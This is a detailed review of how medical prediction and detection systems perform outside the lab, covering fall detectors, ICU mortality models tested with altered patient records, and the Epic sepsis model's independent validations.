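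Tests of consumer watches also often rely on staged falls. Brew and colleagues tested a fall-detection app on three smartwatch models. One of the researchers worked for the app's maker. They used practice falls to adjust the app to each of 22 healthy adults aged 18 to 52, then pushed the blindfolded volunteers onto a crash mat. The app detected 77% of the 226 falls counted, but the real number of falls was probably nearer 140, because the count seems to include a fall twice when the volunteer wore two watches. Brew and colleagues also cite a test in which another watch app, RightMinder, detected only half the falls.

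The newer trial, by Yasmin and colleagues, used shop-bought devices, but with the team's own model. Neither study tested watch manufacturers' built-in fall detection.

### Faults between the body and the model

A wearable detector works only when people charge it and wear it as its developers expected. Strauss, Davoodi and colleagues (2021), in *The Geriatric Acute and Post-Acute Fall Prevention Intervention (GAPcare) II*, planned to have patients charge an Apple Watch at mealtimes and the paired iPhone every night. The watch cannot detect a wearer's fall while it is on its charger. Debard and colleagues cite a market study in which people took their fall sensors off at bedtime. In the trial by Yasmin and colleagues, seven of the eight older participants found it inconvenient to carry a phone near the hip.

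A fall detector can warn the wearer of some faults, such as a low battery, and a monitoring service can call when the device stops sending data. Yasmin and colleagues' app needs 128 readings from both the watch and the phone before it can make a prediction, so it stops making predictions if the two lose contact. A simple timer would detect the lost connection, which otherwise looks the same as a day without falls.

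Other faults go undetected unless the software checks for them. A watch on a bedside table records a steady 1 g, much as it would on a sleeping wearer, so the software needs another signal, such as skin contact, to tell the two apart. It can detect irregular sampling only by checking the time of each reading. At one reading every 32 milliseconds, a window of 128 readings covers about four seconds. If half the readings go missing, the window covers about eight seconds, and a fall takes up half as much of it as it did in training.

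Wearing the device in the wrong place is likely to go unnoticed, because the readings still look like normal movement. Brew and colleagues report that the app detected 92.5% of sideways falls towards the wrist with the watch and 76.3% of those towards the other side. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's totals imply a sensitivity of 74% for all sideways falls, which is lower than both. Switching to a new device can cause a similar problem. Sensitivity ranged from 72% to 82% across the three watch models, though the differences were not statistically significant.

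Yasmin and colleagues also tested what each sensor contributes. F1 was 0.81 with the watch alone, 0.78 with the phone alone, and 0.88 with both. But they trained a separate model for each combination. If one sensor failed during use, a model trained on both would probably do worse than the single-sensor models, because it would receive input unlike anything in its training data.

### Setting the threshold by cost

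Even with perfect input, someone has to choose the alarm threshold. In *costream*, Aderinola and colleagues base this choice on c, the cost of a missed fall divided by the cost of a false alarm. They try 100 thresholds between 0 and 1 and choose the one with the lowest average cost across five groups of participants:

cost = false alarms + c × missed falls

The table shows the results for QUANT, the best of their five methods.

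| c | Chosen threshold | Recall | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 1.68 |

Each additional fall the detector catches brings more false alarms than the last. Raising c from 5 to 10 adds less than two percentage points of recall and about 14 false alarms a day.

The method also worked on nine people whose data had not been used to choose the threshold. At the threshold for c = 2, QUANT detected 19 of their 21 falls, compared with 16 at the default threshold of 0.5. False alarms rose from two to four in seven hours of recordings.

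If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the threshold could be calculated without a search. An alarm is worth giving when the expected loss from staying silent, p × c, exceeds the expected loss from a false alarm, 1 − p. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + c), or 0.09 for c = 10. The threshold chosen for QUANT, 0.19, is about twice as high, so its scores would need correction before this formula could be used.

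The recordings' unrealistic rate of three falls an hour is again a more serious problem. At that rate, moving from the threshold for c = 1 to the one for c = 10 adds about four false alarms for each extra fall caught. For someone who falls three times a year and wears the device all the time, the same change would add about 33,000 false alarms for each extra fall caught, assuming the person is as active as those in the recordings. A manufacturer that set c to 10 and used these thresholds would therefore get far more false alarms than it had meant to accept. Letting the wearer cancel an alarm makes each false alarm less disruptive, but many people would probably stop wearing a watch if they had to cancel 40 alarms a day.

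### Cameras and thermal sensors

A wall-mounted camera still works when the person has taken off their watch, but it covers only its field of view. The six care facilities in *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* had no cameras in residents' private bathrooms.

Debard and colleagues filmed seven older people at home for months and tested their software on the 24 hours before each of 21 falls. The software compares each image with a stored background to find the person. On staged falls, its sensitivity was 88%. At home, even the most sensitive setting detected only 13 of the 21 falls, and it gave about 179 false alarms a day. Furniture or walking aids hid at least part of the person after two-thirds of the falls. People who sat still for a long time gradually became part of the stored background, and when they got up, the software detected a "ghost" where they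 had been. Staged videos that last a few minutes would rarely reveal this problem.

Kamo and colleagues' newer system uses a depth camera, which measures distances, and tracks 18 points on the body. After an update based on failures with the first four residents, it detected 23 of 34 falls (68%) by the other residents. Its precision was 42%, which implies 32 false alarms, or one about every four and a half days. The residents fell about once every four days, and for someone who falls three times a year, the same detector would have a precision of about 2%.

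Thermal sensors record heat, so they show the shape of a body but not the face. In *TAFALL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) detected 98% of more than 3,000 staged falls with a cheap thermal sensor. They then ran the system for 27 days in four rooms of two care facilities and reported a false alarm rate of 0.00126%. This is a share of samples, so it does not directly show how often the alarm would sound. The system can analyse 20 images a second, or 1.7 million a day. If each image counts as a sample, the rate means about 22 wrong results a day per room, which might come in a few bursts. One false alarm occurred when a backpack blocked the heat from a person's torso, and another when the system mistook a warm patch on a bed for a body.

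Junca and Junca, who founded the company that makes the device they tested, used a general-purpose model instead. When sound and movement suggest that something has happened, their device sends a short thermal video to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model that also accepts video and sound, with a prompt to determine whether someone fell. If the answer is yes, the device says, "Are you okay?"

The system was tested on laboratory recordings of staged falls and on eight days of recordings from an occupied bedroom. It was compared with a classifier trained on the laboratory data and with a simple rule that flags a sudden drop in height. In the table, "hidden" falls ended behind furniture or outside the picture, and "ordinary clips" come from 76 hours of everyday life.

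| Method | Laboratory falls detected | Visible falls detected at home | Hidden falls detected at home | False alarms on ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, prompt in use | 69% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 395 |
| Gemini, one sentence removed | 83% | 9 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 73 |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 6 of 9 | 8 of 15 | 45 of 395 |
| Height-drop rule | 94% | 7 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 76 of 395 |

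The two conventional detectors did best in the laboratory, but in the bedroom they would have given 14 and 24 false alarms a day. Gemini gave none, with a 95% upper limit of 1.2 a day. Junca and Junca left one afternoon out of this count, when the team was testing the device's response to falls. Gemini reported one fall that afternoon, after someone dropped behind the bed and came back on all fours about ten seconds later. If the afternoon were counted as everyday life, Gemini would have given one alarm in 80 hours. All the falls were staged, and those at home took place in a single room.

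The sentence they removed from the prompt stated that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. The team had added it because an earlier prompt led the model to classify deliberate lying down as a fall. Gemini also applied it to people lying at the edge of the picture. In 16 of its 20 misses at home, Gemini described someone losing balance or collapsing in its written explanation but answered "no fall". Anyone reading the explanation would have spotted the mistake, but the device does nothing after a negative answer. Without the sentence, Gemini wrongly classified both deliberate lie-downs in the test as falls.

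Junca and Junca also reduced the laboratory images from 32 × 24 pixels to 16 × 12, which lowered sensitivity from 69% to 48%. At 8 × 6, sensitivity was 34%. False alarms hardly increased, so a household with a coarser sensor would get no warning that the detector was missing more falls. Li and colleagues' model, designed for thermal images, still detected 96% of staged falls at 20 × 15 pixels. Removing the sound from the home clips reduced the visible falls that Gemini caught from four to two.

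Updates to the model can have a similar effect. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 86% of the laboratory falls, version 3.7 detected 80% and version 3.8 detected 69%. A device that switched to each new version automatically would have detected fewer falls each time, without any visible fault. Sending an identical request to the same version twice changed the answer for 41 of 1,001 laboratory clips, almost all of them falls.

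Gemini also gave no alarm for any of the 22 clips that began with a person on the floor after a fall, including some from a simulated long lie of about 20 minutes. The prompt included only a question about whether someone had collapsed. Junca and Junca recommend a separate question about whether anyone is on the floor now, and for how long.

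## Intensive-care risk models tested on patients in critical condition

Fall detectors mainly track movement, whereas intensive-care units record patients' heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, temperature, blood oxygen and blood tests. Researchers train models on these records to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital. If the estimate rises when a patient gets worse, a doctor could respond sooner.

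Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, altered the records of patients who had survived, pushing vital signs into dangerous ranges to check whether the models' predicted risk went up. According to their summary, the models failed to recognise 66% of injuries. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, goes further and states that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if current models were in use. The experiment can't support that claim, because the team trained the models itself on public data and the injured cases were artificial. It did expose some defects that ordinary testing had missed.

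### From two days of readings to a risk of death

Most of the results come from models trained on MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. The team used 21,139 intensive-care stays, of which 13.2% ended in death. Each record holds 17 measurements, hour by hour, for the first 48 hours. The tests centred on three models:

- Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It cannot take in a time series, so the team gave it 714 summary figures, such as the average and the highest value of each measurement over parts of the 48 hours.
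- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes the hours in order and carries information forward from one to the next.
- A channel-wise LSTM processes each measurement separately before combining them. It has about 20 times as many adjustable numbers as the plain LSTM.

The team then calibrated the scores and chose an alarm threshold for each model, mainly by F1 score. For the LSTM, the threshold was a predicted risk of 0.22.

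### Three ways to make a patient critically ill

The altered patients all started from seed records of real survivors. For most tests, Pias and colleagues used five seeds whose readings they considered healthy.

The simplest method changes one vital sign, such as the breathing rate. The software replaces all 48 hourly values with random values around a chosen level and leaves everything else unchanged. It repeats this with the level set to each whole number between the lowest and highest values in the data. For example, it can change the record of a patient who took about 15 breaths a minute to show about 5, or about 40, for two days. This method produced 7,075 cases.

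The team also changed several signs together, making 42,500 cases by varying pairs, such as breathing and heart rate, and 126,950 by moving six signs at once into their critically high or low ranges.

The last method, gradient ascent, lets a trained model determine the changes. Ordinary training keeps the patients fixed and adjusts the model's numbers. Here the model stays fixed and the software adjusts the patient. It calculates how strongly the predicted risk responds to each input (the gradient) and takes a small step in the direction that raises the risk:

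new value = old value + step size × gradient

Repeated gradient steps turn a stable patient record into a deteriorating one. In one case, systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two blood-pressure figures, fell from 126 to 68 over 170 steps. The team made 12 cases this way from three further seeds. Because the gradients came from the LSTM, the cases follow the changes to which that model is most sensitive, so the test probably makes it look better than it is.

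The 177,507 test cases, including 970 based on coma scores, were all derived from a handful of survivors. They can show in fine detail how a model responds, but only for patients similar to those few.

### What happened to the predicted risk

The LSTM and logistic regression each classified about 38% of the single-sign cases correctly, and the channel-wise LSTM 22%. The test set includes normal readings as well as dangerous ones, so these figures are not the share of dangerous cases that the models flagged. A program that never gave an alarm would classify the normal readings correctly, and the last column of the table shows its score, calculated from the thesis's results. Pias's doctoral thesis, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (2025), lists the results for each sign and the ranges that count as critical.

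| Vital sign changed | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression | No alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 65% | 13% | 59% | 13% |
| Temperature | 59% | 23% | 46% | 23% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Blood oxygen | 11% | 11% | 39% | 11% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 35% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Blood glucose | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Average | 38% | 22% | 38% | 22% |

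The channel-wise LSTM did almost no better than a model that never flags anything. If the models flagged no normal readings, the channel-wise LSTM flagged about 1% of the dangerous cases, and the LSTM and logistic regression only about a fifth, averaged over the six signs. No model flagged any dangerous level of glucose or diastolic pressure.

Most vital signs are dangerous when too high or too low, so a graph of risk against the reading should be U-shaped. Of the three models, only the LSTM produced such a curve, and only for systolic pressure. Logistic regression has a fixed weight for each input, so its risk estimate can only rise or only fall as a reading increases. In one layer of the LSTM, the average activity of the 16 units, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.14 between normal and fast breathing but by only 0.01 between normal and slow breathing.

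When six signs were critical at once, the channel-wise LSTM was correct in 69% of cases, the LSTM in 46% and logistic regression in 6%. Logistic regression predicted a lower risk for every case with six high readings than for the healthy seed. Most of its weights were negative, including a strongly negative one for temperature, so high readings lowered the predicted risk.

Two doctors estimated the risk of death for a few of these patients. One patient had a systolic pressure of 52, a heart rate of 21, a glucose level of 22 mg/dL (below 54 counts as critical) and an oxygen saturation of 34%. The doctors estimated this patient's risk at 75% and 95%, while the LSTM's estimate was 8%.

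Using other models helped only in part. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, responded more strongly than the LSTM to fast breathing and low temperature but still missed slow breathing and fever. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, responded well to most signs but not to very fast breathing.

### A severe coma score with a risk near zero

The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness by adding scores for eye opening (1 to 4), movement (1 to 6) and speech (1 to 5). A total of 8 or less indicates a severe injury. One test patient, scored E4M1V3, opens their eyes spontaneously, does not move even in response to pain, and speaks in inappropriate words. The total is 8, yet the channel-wise LSTM predicted a near-zero risk of death for this patient and for 14 other severe cases.

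Its errors made no medical sense. A patient with the same eye and movement scores but normal speech, for a total of 10, got a risk of 0.01. Another with slightly better movement, for a total of 12, got 0.58. The plain LSTM also rated one severe injury much less dangerous than a moderate one. Logistic regression gave every severe case a risk of at least 0.3 and every mild case a low risk.

Pias and colleagues conclude that a simpler model may suit such scores better. The input format may also have mattered. Logistic regression received each coma score as a number on a scale, so the weight it learned for each score applied to every level, including rare ones. The neural networks received each level as a separate category and had to learn from the data that 1 is worse than 2.

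The team tested all 120 combinations of the three scores, some of which are hard to imagine in a real patient. One example is the severe case that the plain LSTM underrated, a patient who converses normally but neither opens their eyes nor moves.

The study's headline figure of 66% may come from these tests. The study doesn't show how the figure was calculated, but it uses the word "injury" mainly for coma-score cases, and both LSTMs had an accuracy of 33% on them. Axios, in *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025), reported that the models recognised 34% of injuries on average. If the 66% does come from the coma-score cases, it leaves out logistic regression, which scored 100% on them.

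### Why held-out data did not reveal the problem

On ordinary held-out patients, an LSTM in Pias's thesis had an AUROC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, and it flagged 58% of the patients who died. The accuracy is unimpressive, since predicting survival for everyone would be right about 87% of the time, but these figures give no sign that the model ignores glucose.

One reason is that the test set has few deaths and even fewer extreme readings. It contains 15% of the records, or roughly 3,200 patients, of whom about 400 died. Only two of the patients had critically low glucose. One of them died, and the LSTM did not predict that death, but one error among 3,200 patients barely changes the overall scores.

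The training data has the same gaps. Patients who died had an average systolic pressure of 117, against 121 for survivors, and the two groups' average temperatures differed by less than 0.1 °C. Patients who died also breathed slightly more slowly on average than survivors. A model trained only on such records is unlikely to learn that fast breathing or fever is dangerous.

Treatment helps to explain why the two groups look alike. When a patient's blood pressure collapses, staff give drugs to raise it, and when breathing fails, they connect a ventilator. Many of these patients survive, so their records show a dangerous reading followed by a good outcome. From such records, a model learns the risk of death among patients who get prompt treatment. A low estimate can be accurate for those patients, but using it to justify withholding treatment would be dangerous because the estimate assumes that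 treatment is given.

A successful model could further weaken the link between predictions and outcomes, because its alarms would lead to treatment that prevents the predicted deaths. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which retraining a model on data affected by its own use could make it worse.

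Standard methods for handling the shortage of deaths in the training data did not help much. The team tried two resampling methods, SMOTE and ADASYN, which create artificial deaths by blending the records of similar patients who died. With SMOTE, the training set had almost as many deaths as survivals, but the LSTM still predicted low risk for patients with very fast breathing, high temperature or high systolic pressure. ADASYN improved the response to high systolic pressure but did poorly elsewhere. Giving each real death about six times the weight of a survival made little difference. Because the artificial records are blends of real ones, hardly any will have very low glucose if hardly anyone in the data died with it.

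### Missing readings filled with normal ones

Intensive-care records have many gaps because staff take some measurements only a few times a day and sensors come loose. The neural networks need a value for every hour, so the software fills each gap with the previous reading or, if there is none, a value from the normal range.

If an oxygen sensor shows 97% and falls off after ten hours, the software enters 97% for the remaining 38 hours, even if the patient's true level drops to 80%. If nobody ever attached the sensor, the software enters a normal value for all 48 hours. In both cases, the oxygen values are those of a healthy patient. Logistic regression has a similar problem because it uses the training data's average in place of a missing summary.

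The neural networks also receive a missingness mask, an extra set of inputs that marks each value as measured or filled in. With a mask, a model can learn to give less weight to an oxygen level last measured 38 hours ago. But the mask can't recover the true 80%, and it doesn't record why the value is missing. Staff tend to measure stable patients less often, so a model may learn to associate gaps with lower risk and could then lower its risk estimate when a sensor falls off. If a loose sensor keeps sending false values, the mask marks them as measured.

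Measurement habits also differ between hospitals. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that the pattern of measurements helped to predict death, but the benefit varied between settings and was particularly sensitive to changes in the timing and availability of measurements. Adapting the models recovered some of the lost performance. Missing data are also a problem for hospital models in daily use, and a separate warning that a vital sign has gone unmeasured for too long would at least let staff see the failure.

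A mask cannot help when the available measurements don't reflect the patient's decline. In *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation*, every model missed one patient because the recorded laboratory values did not clearly show the deterioration. The highest predicted risk for that patient was 18%.

The mask may also have affected the tests with altered patient data. Pias and colleagues describe replacing the values of a vital sign but do not mention updating its mask. If they left the mask unchanged, the neural networks received many extreme readings marked as filled in rather than measured, which could have weakened the networks' response to them.

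### How realistic are the altered patients?

Some of the altered patients could not exist, such as one in the single-sign tests with an oxygen saturation of 0% for two days and every other reading normal. The seed patients are also less healthy than the description suggests. Three of the five had an average diastolic pressure below 60, which is critical by the study's own definition. The average for all patients in MIMIC-III is 61, so it is reasonable for a model to treat such a reading as ordinary.

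Pias and colleagues acknowledge that the altered patients differ far more from the training data than ordinary test patients do, and that poor performance was therefore "somewhat expected". They still consider the failures unacceptable because a hospital could see patients in such conditions. This argument is reasonable for slow breathing with otherwise normal readings, which can happen early in an opioid overdose, but it does not apply to the impossible cases.

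Results on real patients suggest that the altered records exaggerate how often the model misses patients in critical condition. The LSTM in the thesis flagged none of the altered patients with dangerous glucose levels, 18% of those with dangerous breathing rates and 8% of those with dangerous systolic pressures. But among real patients who died, it flagged 73% of those with critically high glucose, 66% of those with very fast breathing and 78% of those with very low systolic pressure. Among patients who died with normal readings, it flagged only 54% to 61%. Real patients seldom have only one abnormal sign, and the model probably responds to the others. It could still miss a patient whose only abnormal sign is one extreme reading.

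The labels are a more serious weakness. Two doctors rated 18 cases, and the team inferred the other 177,489 labels from published ranges for vital signs. The team counted a record as a death if its readings stayed in a critical range. The doctors were less certain. They put the risk for one patient with a falling temperature at 40% and 30%, and they disagreed more about another, at 90% and 40%.

Most real patients with critical readings survive. The thesis describes 65 test patients with critically high glucose as high-risk cases, but the rates in its results imply that only 15 of them (23%) died. Of 29 patients with very slow breathing, three died. An accurate model would give patients with such high glucose an average risk of about 0.23, which is close to the alarm threshold, and patients with such slow breathing about 0.10, which is well below it. The test would often count those estimates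 as failures.

Risk of death is also a poor measure of whether someone needs help. A patient with very low blood sugar needs glucose within minutes but may be in little danger of dying if treated promptly. A bedside monitor or a simple rule can flag a single extreme reading without a learned model. Pias and colleagues suggest using fixed medical rules to identify obvious emergencies before the model scores the rest, though they warn that such rules take a lot of work to write for data that changes over time.

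The strongest findings don't depend on the labels. Whatever the correct risk is, a patient's predicted risk should not fall when six vital signs become critically high, and a patient with a severe coma score should not get a lower predicted risk than one with a moderate score and the same eye and speech scores.

Two later papers also examine how predictions respond to altered records. *Vital Trace* (2026) describes a check that moves abnormal readings towards normal, for example by raising oxygen saturation to 95% when it is below 92%. The check counts how often the predicted risk falls, so nobody has to decide which altered patients would have died. *DeVisE* (2025) uses altered vital signs to test language models that predict death in intensive care. Neither paper repeats the original experiment on the same models.

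### Teaching a model the normal ranges

Pias went on to build medical knowledge into the training. For each vital sign, the thesis defines an expected risk that rises on both sides of the average:

expected risk = a × z² + b

Here z is the distance from the average in standard deviations, b is a baseline risk and a sets how steeply the risk rises. In the thesis's example, a systolic pressure of 200 is four standard deviations above the average, so with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 the expected risk is 0.26. Training penalizes the model for each vital sign by the squared difference between its prediction and the expected risk.

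The new LSTM flagged 94% of the altered patients with dangerous glucose levels, up from none, and 97% of those with dangerous systolic pressures, up from 8%. On real patients, the share of deaths it flagged rose only from 58% to 65%, while precision fell from 40% to 26% and AUROC from 0.85 to 0.77. It raised a dozen or more extra false alarms for each additional death it flagged.

Among patients with critically high glucose, the new model flagged all 15 who died, compared with 11 before, but it also flagged 48 of the 50 who survived. For these patients, it did little more than detect high glucose. The penalty can also move estimates in the wrong direction. If a patient is dying of something else and the model correctly predicts a risk of 0.7, the penalty for the systolic reading in the example lowers the estimate towards 0.26.

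Pias argues that more false alarms are often justified in intensive care, where missing a patient in crisis may do far more harm than a false alarm. But a hospital that wanted to predict more deaths could simply lower the original model's threshold. Because that model ranks patients by risk better, it would probably reach the same sensitivity with fewer false alarms.

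## The Epic sepsis model in hospital use

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic sepsis model on real patients, whereas Pias and colleagues built their intensive-care models for research. Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Common signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in many other illnesses, so doctors can easily miss sepsis early on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

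### How the original model scored patients

Epic Systems released the sepsis model in 2018 as part of its electronic record software, which it sells to more than half of US hospitals. The original version used logistic regression to weigh the items in a patient's record. A penalty during training kept the weights small, which made the model less likely to fit chance patterns. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

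The software calculated a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8. Staff who received an alert were meant to examine the patient and consider treatment, mainly antibiotics and fluids.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used billing codes to decide which patients in the training data had had sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. Patients whose sepsis was never recognised, and so never billed, are labelled as not having had it.

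### The first independent test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent test of the model in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A hospitalisation counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis.

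The model's AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's internal documents and studies Epic had published with health systems gave 0.76 to 0.83.

At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). Its precision was 12%, so staff would need to examine about eight flagged patients for each case found, if they examined each patient only once. If they went back every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 examinations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

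A low score offered little reassurance. Among the patients the model did not flag, 5.4% had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

The model was even less useful for patients who got antibiotics late, though they had the most to gain from a warning. Of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. Staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find one such case. About 40% of the 1,709 patients the model missed, or some 680, were also treated late. The model therefore flagged only about a fifth of the patients treated late.

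### Predictions made after doctors have acted

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture to look for bacteria and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The doctor may also order antibiotics and fluids. These orders often enter the electronic record before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and a model that uses the record can raise its score because of them. In an ordinary evaluation, that counts as a correct early prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

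Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the original Epic model's performance depended on such predictions in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, including 3,766 (4.9%) with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The team took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

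| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order for tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A precision of 5% is no better than picking patients at random, since 4.9% of them had sepsis. The order for blood cultures made the most difference of any single order. AUROC was 0.53 when the team counted only predictions made before that order, and 0.61 when they counted only those made before the order for fluids.

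Part of the drop also occurs because early predictions are based on less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders in their record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model on vital signs, nurses' assessments, basic facts such as age, and information from past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. The Epic model's use of information that reflects doctors' suspicions may therefore account for less than half of its loss.

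Using each patient's highest score may also have made the model look slightly worse than it was. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, which left little time for a high score to appear. Patients who had neither sepsis nor any of these orders kept receiving scores until discharge, often for days, and a longer series is more likely to include a high score by chance. This could explain why the model came out below 0.5. It would not make the model useful as an early warning, since the simple model was also near chance.

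Tests elsewhere found similar delays. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert appeared at some point in 41% of the visits with sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window for sepsis was only 14.7%. Researchers in another study, which used data from 2019 and 2020, wrote that the model "appears to predict sepsis long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis", according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

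### Epic's reply and the redesign

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, telling MedCity News (2021) that the researchers had left out the analysis and fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. It also objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. The second objection is weak because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed. Fine-tuning might have helped, but many hospitals install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

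The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. It replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model.

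The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

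### How well the new version works

Wong and colleagues tested the new version in live use at four US health systems, including Michigan, and calculated the old model's scores for the same patients. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently, with its predictions hidden from staff, at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in New England. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues also studied silent predictions in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), but they used the standard version that Epic supplies, at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. All three teams used versions of the Sepsis-3 definition. The table gives results per hospital visit.

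| | Four health systems | Mass General Brigham | Tufts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Retrained on local records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visits with sepsis | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 60% (fixed by the team) | 82% | 62% |
| Precision | 13% to 26% | 11% | 14.5% |

The new version of the Epic sepsis model did better than the old one at all four health systems and at every threshold. On the same visits, the old model had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and at a sensitivity of 60% its precision was only 7% to 14%.

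It also depends much less on doctors' orders. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Since staff could see the alerts, some of the orders may have been responses to them. An alert that prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics can also make a doubtful case more likely to be recorded as sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

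The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoids the problem. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of performance for Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics. This is largely because their definition dated the onset of sepsis to the first culture or antibiotic, so the AUROC of 0.89 already excluded most later predictions. The first lactate order is a more informative cutoff because doctors can order that test earlier. AUROC was 0.75 for predictions made before it, well above the old model's 0.47 at Michigan, though the two studies used different patients and definitions.

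These overall figures also depend on the mix of patients. About two-thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A threshold suited to that group caught 69% of sepsis cases but flagged more than a third of the patients.

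Hospitals cannot simply copy one another's thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Some patients met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable prediction, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count, a basic laboratory test, is available. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Many of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that doctors needed no warning.

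The definition of sepsis leaves a more serious gap. Sepsis-3, as these teams applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected does not count as a case. If the model also missed that patient, neither the hospital's records nor the published sensitivity would show the failure.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

A per-visit figure is based on whether the model flagged a patient at some point during the visit. But ward staff receive separate alerts and have to decide each time whether the patient needs attention now.

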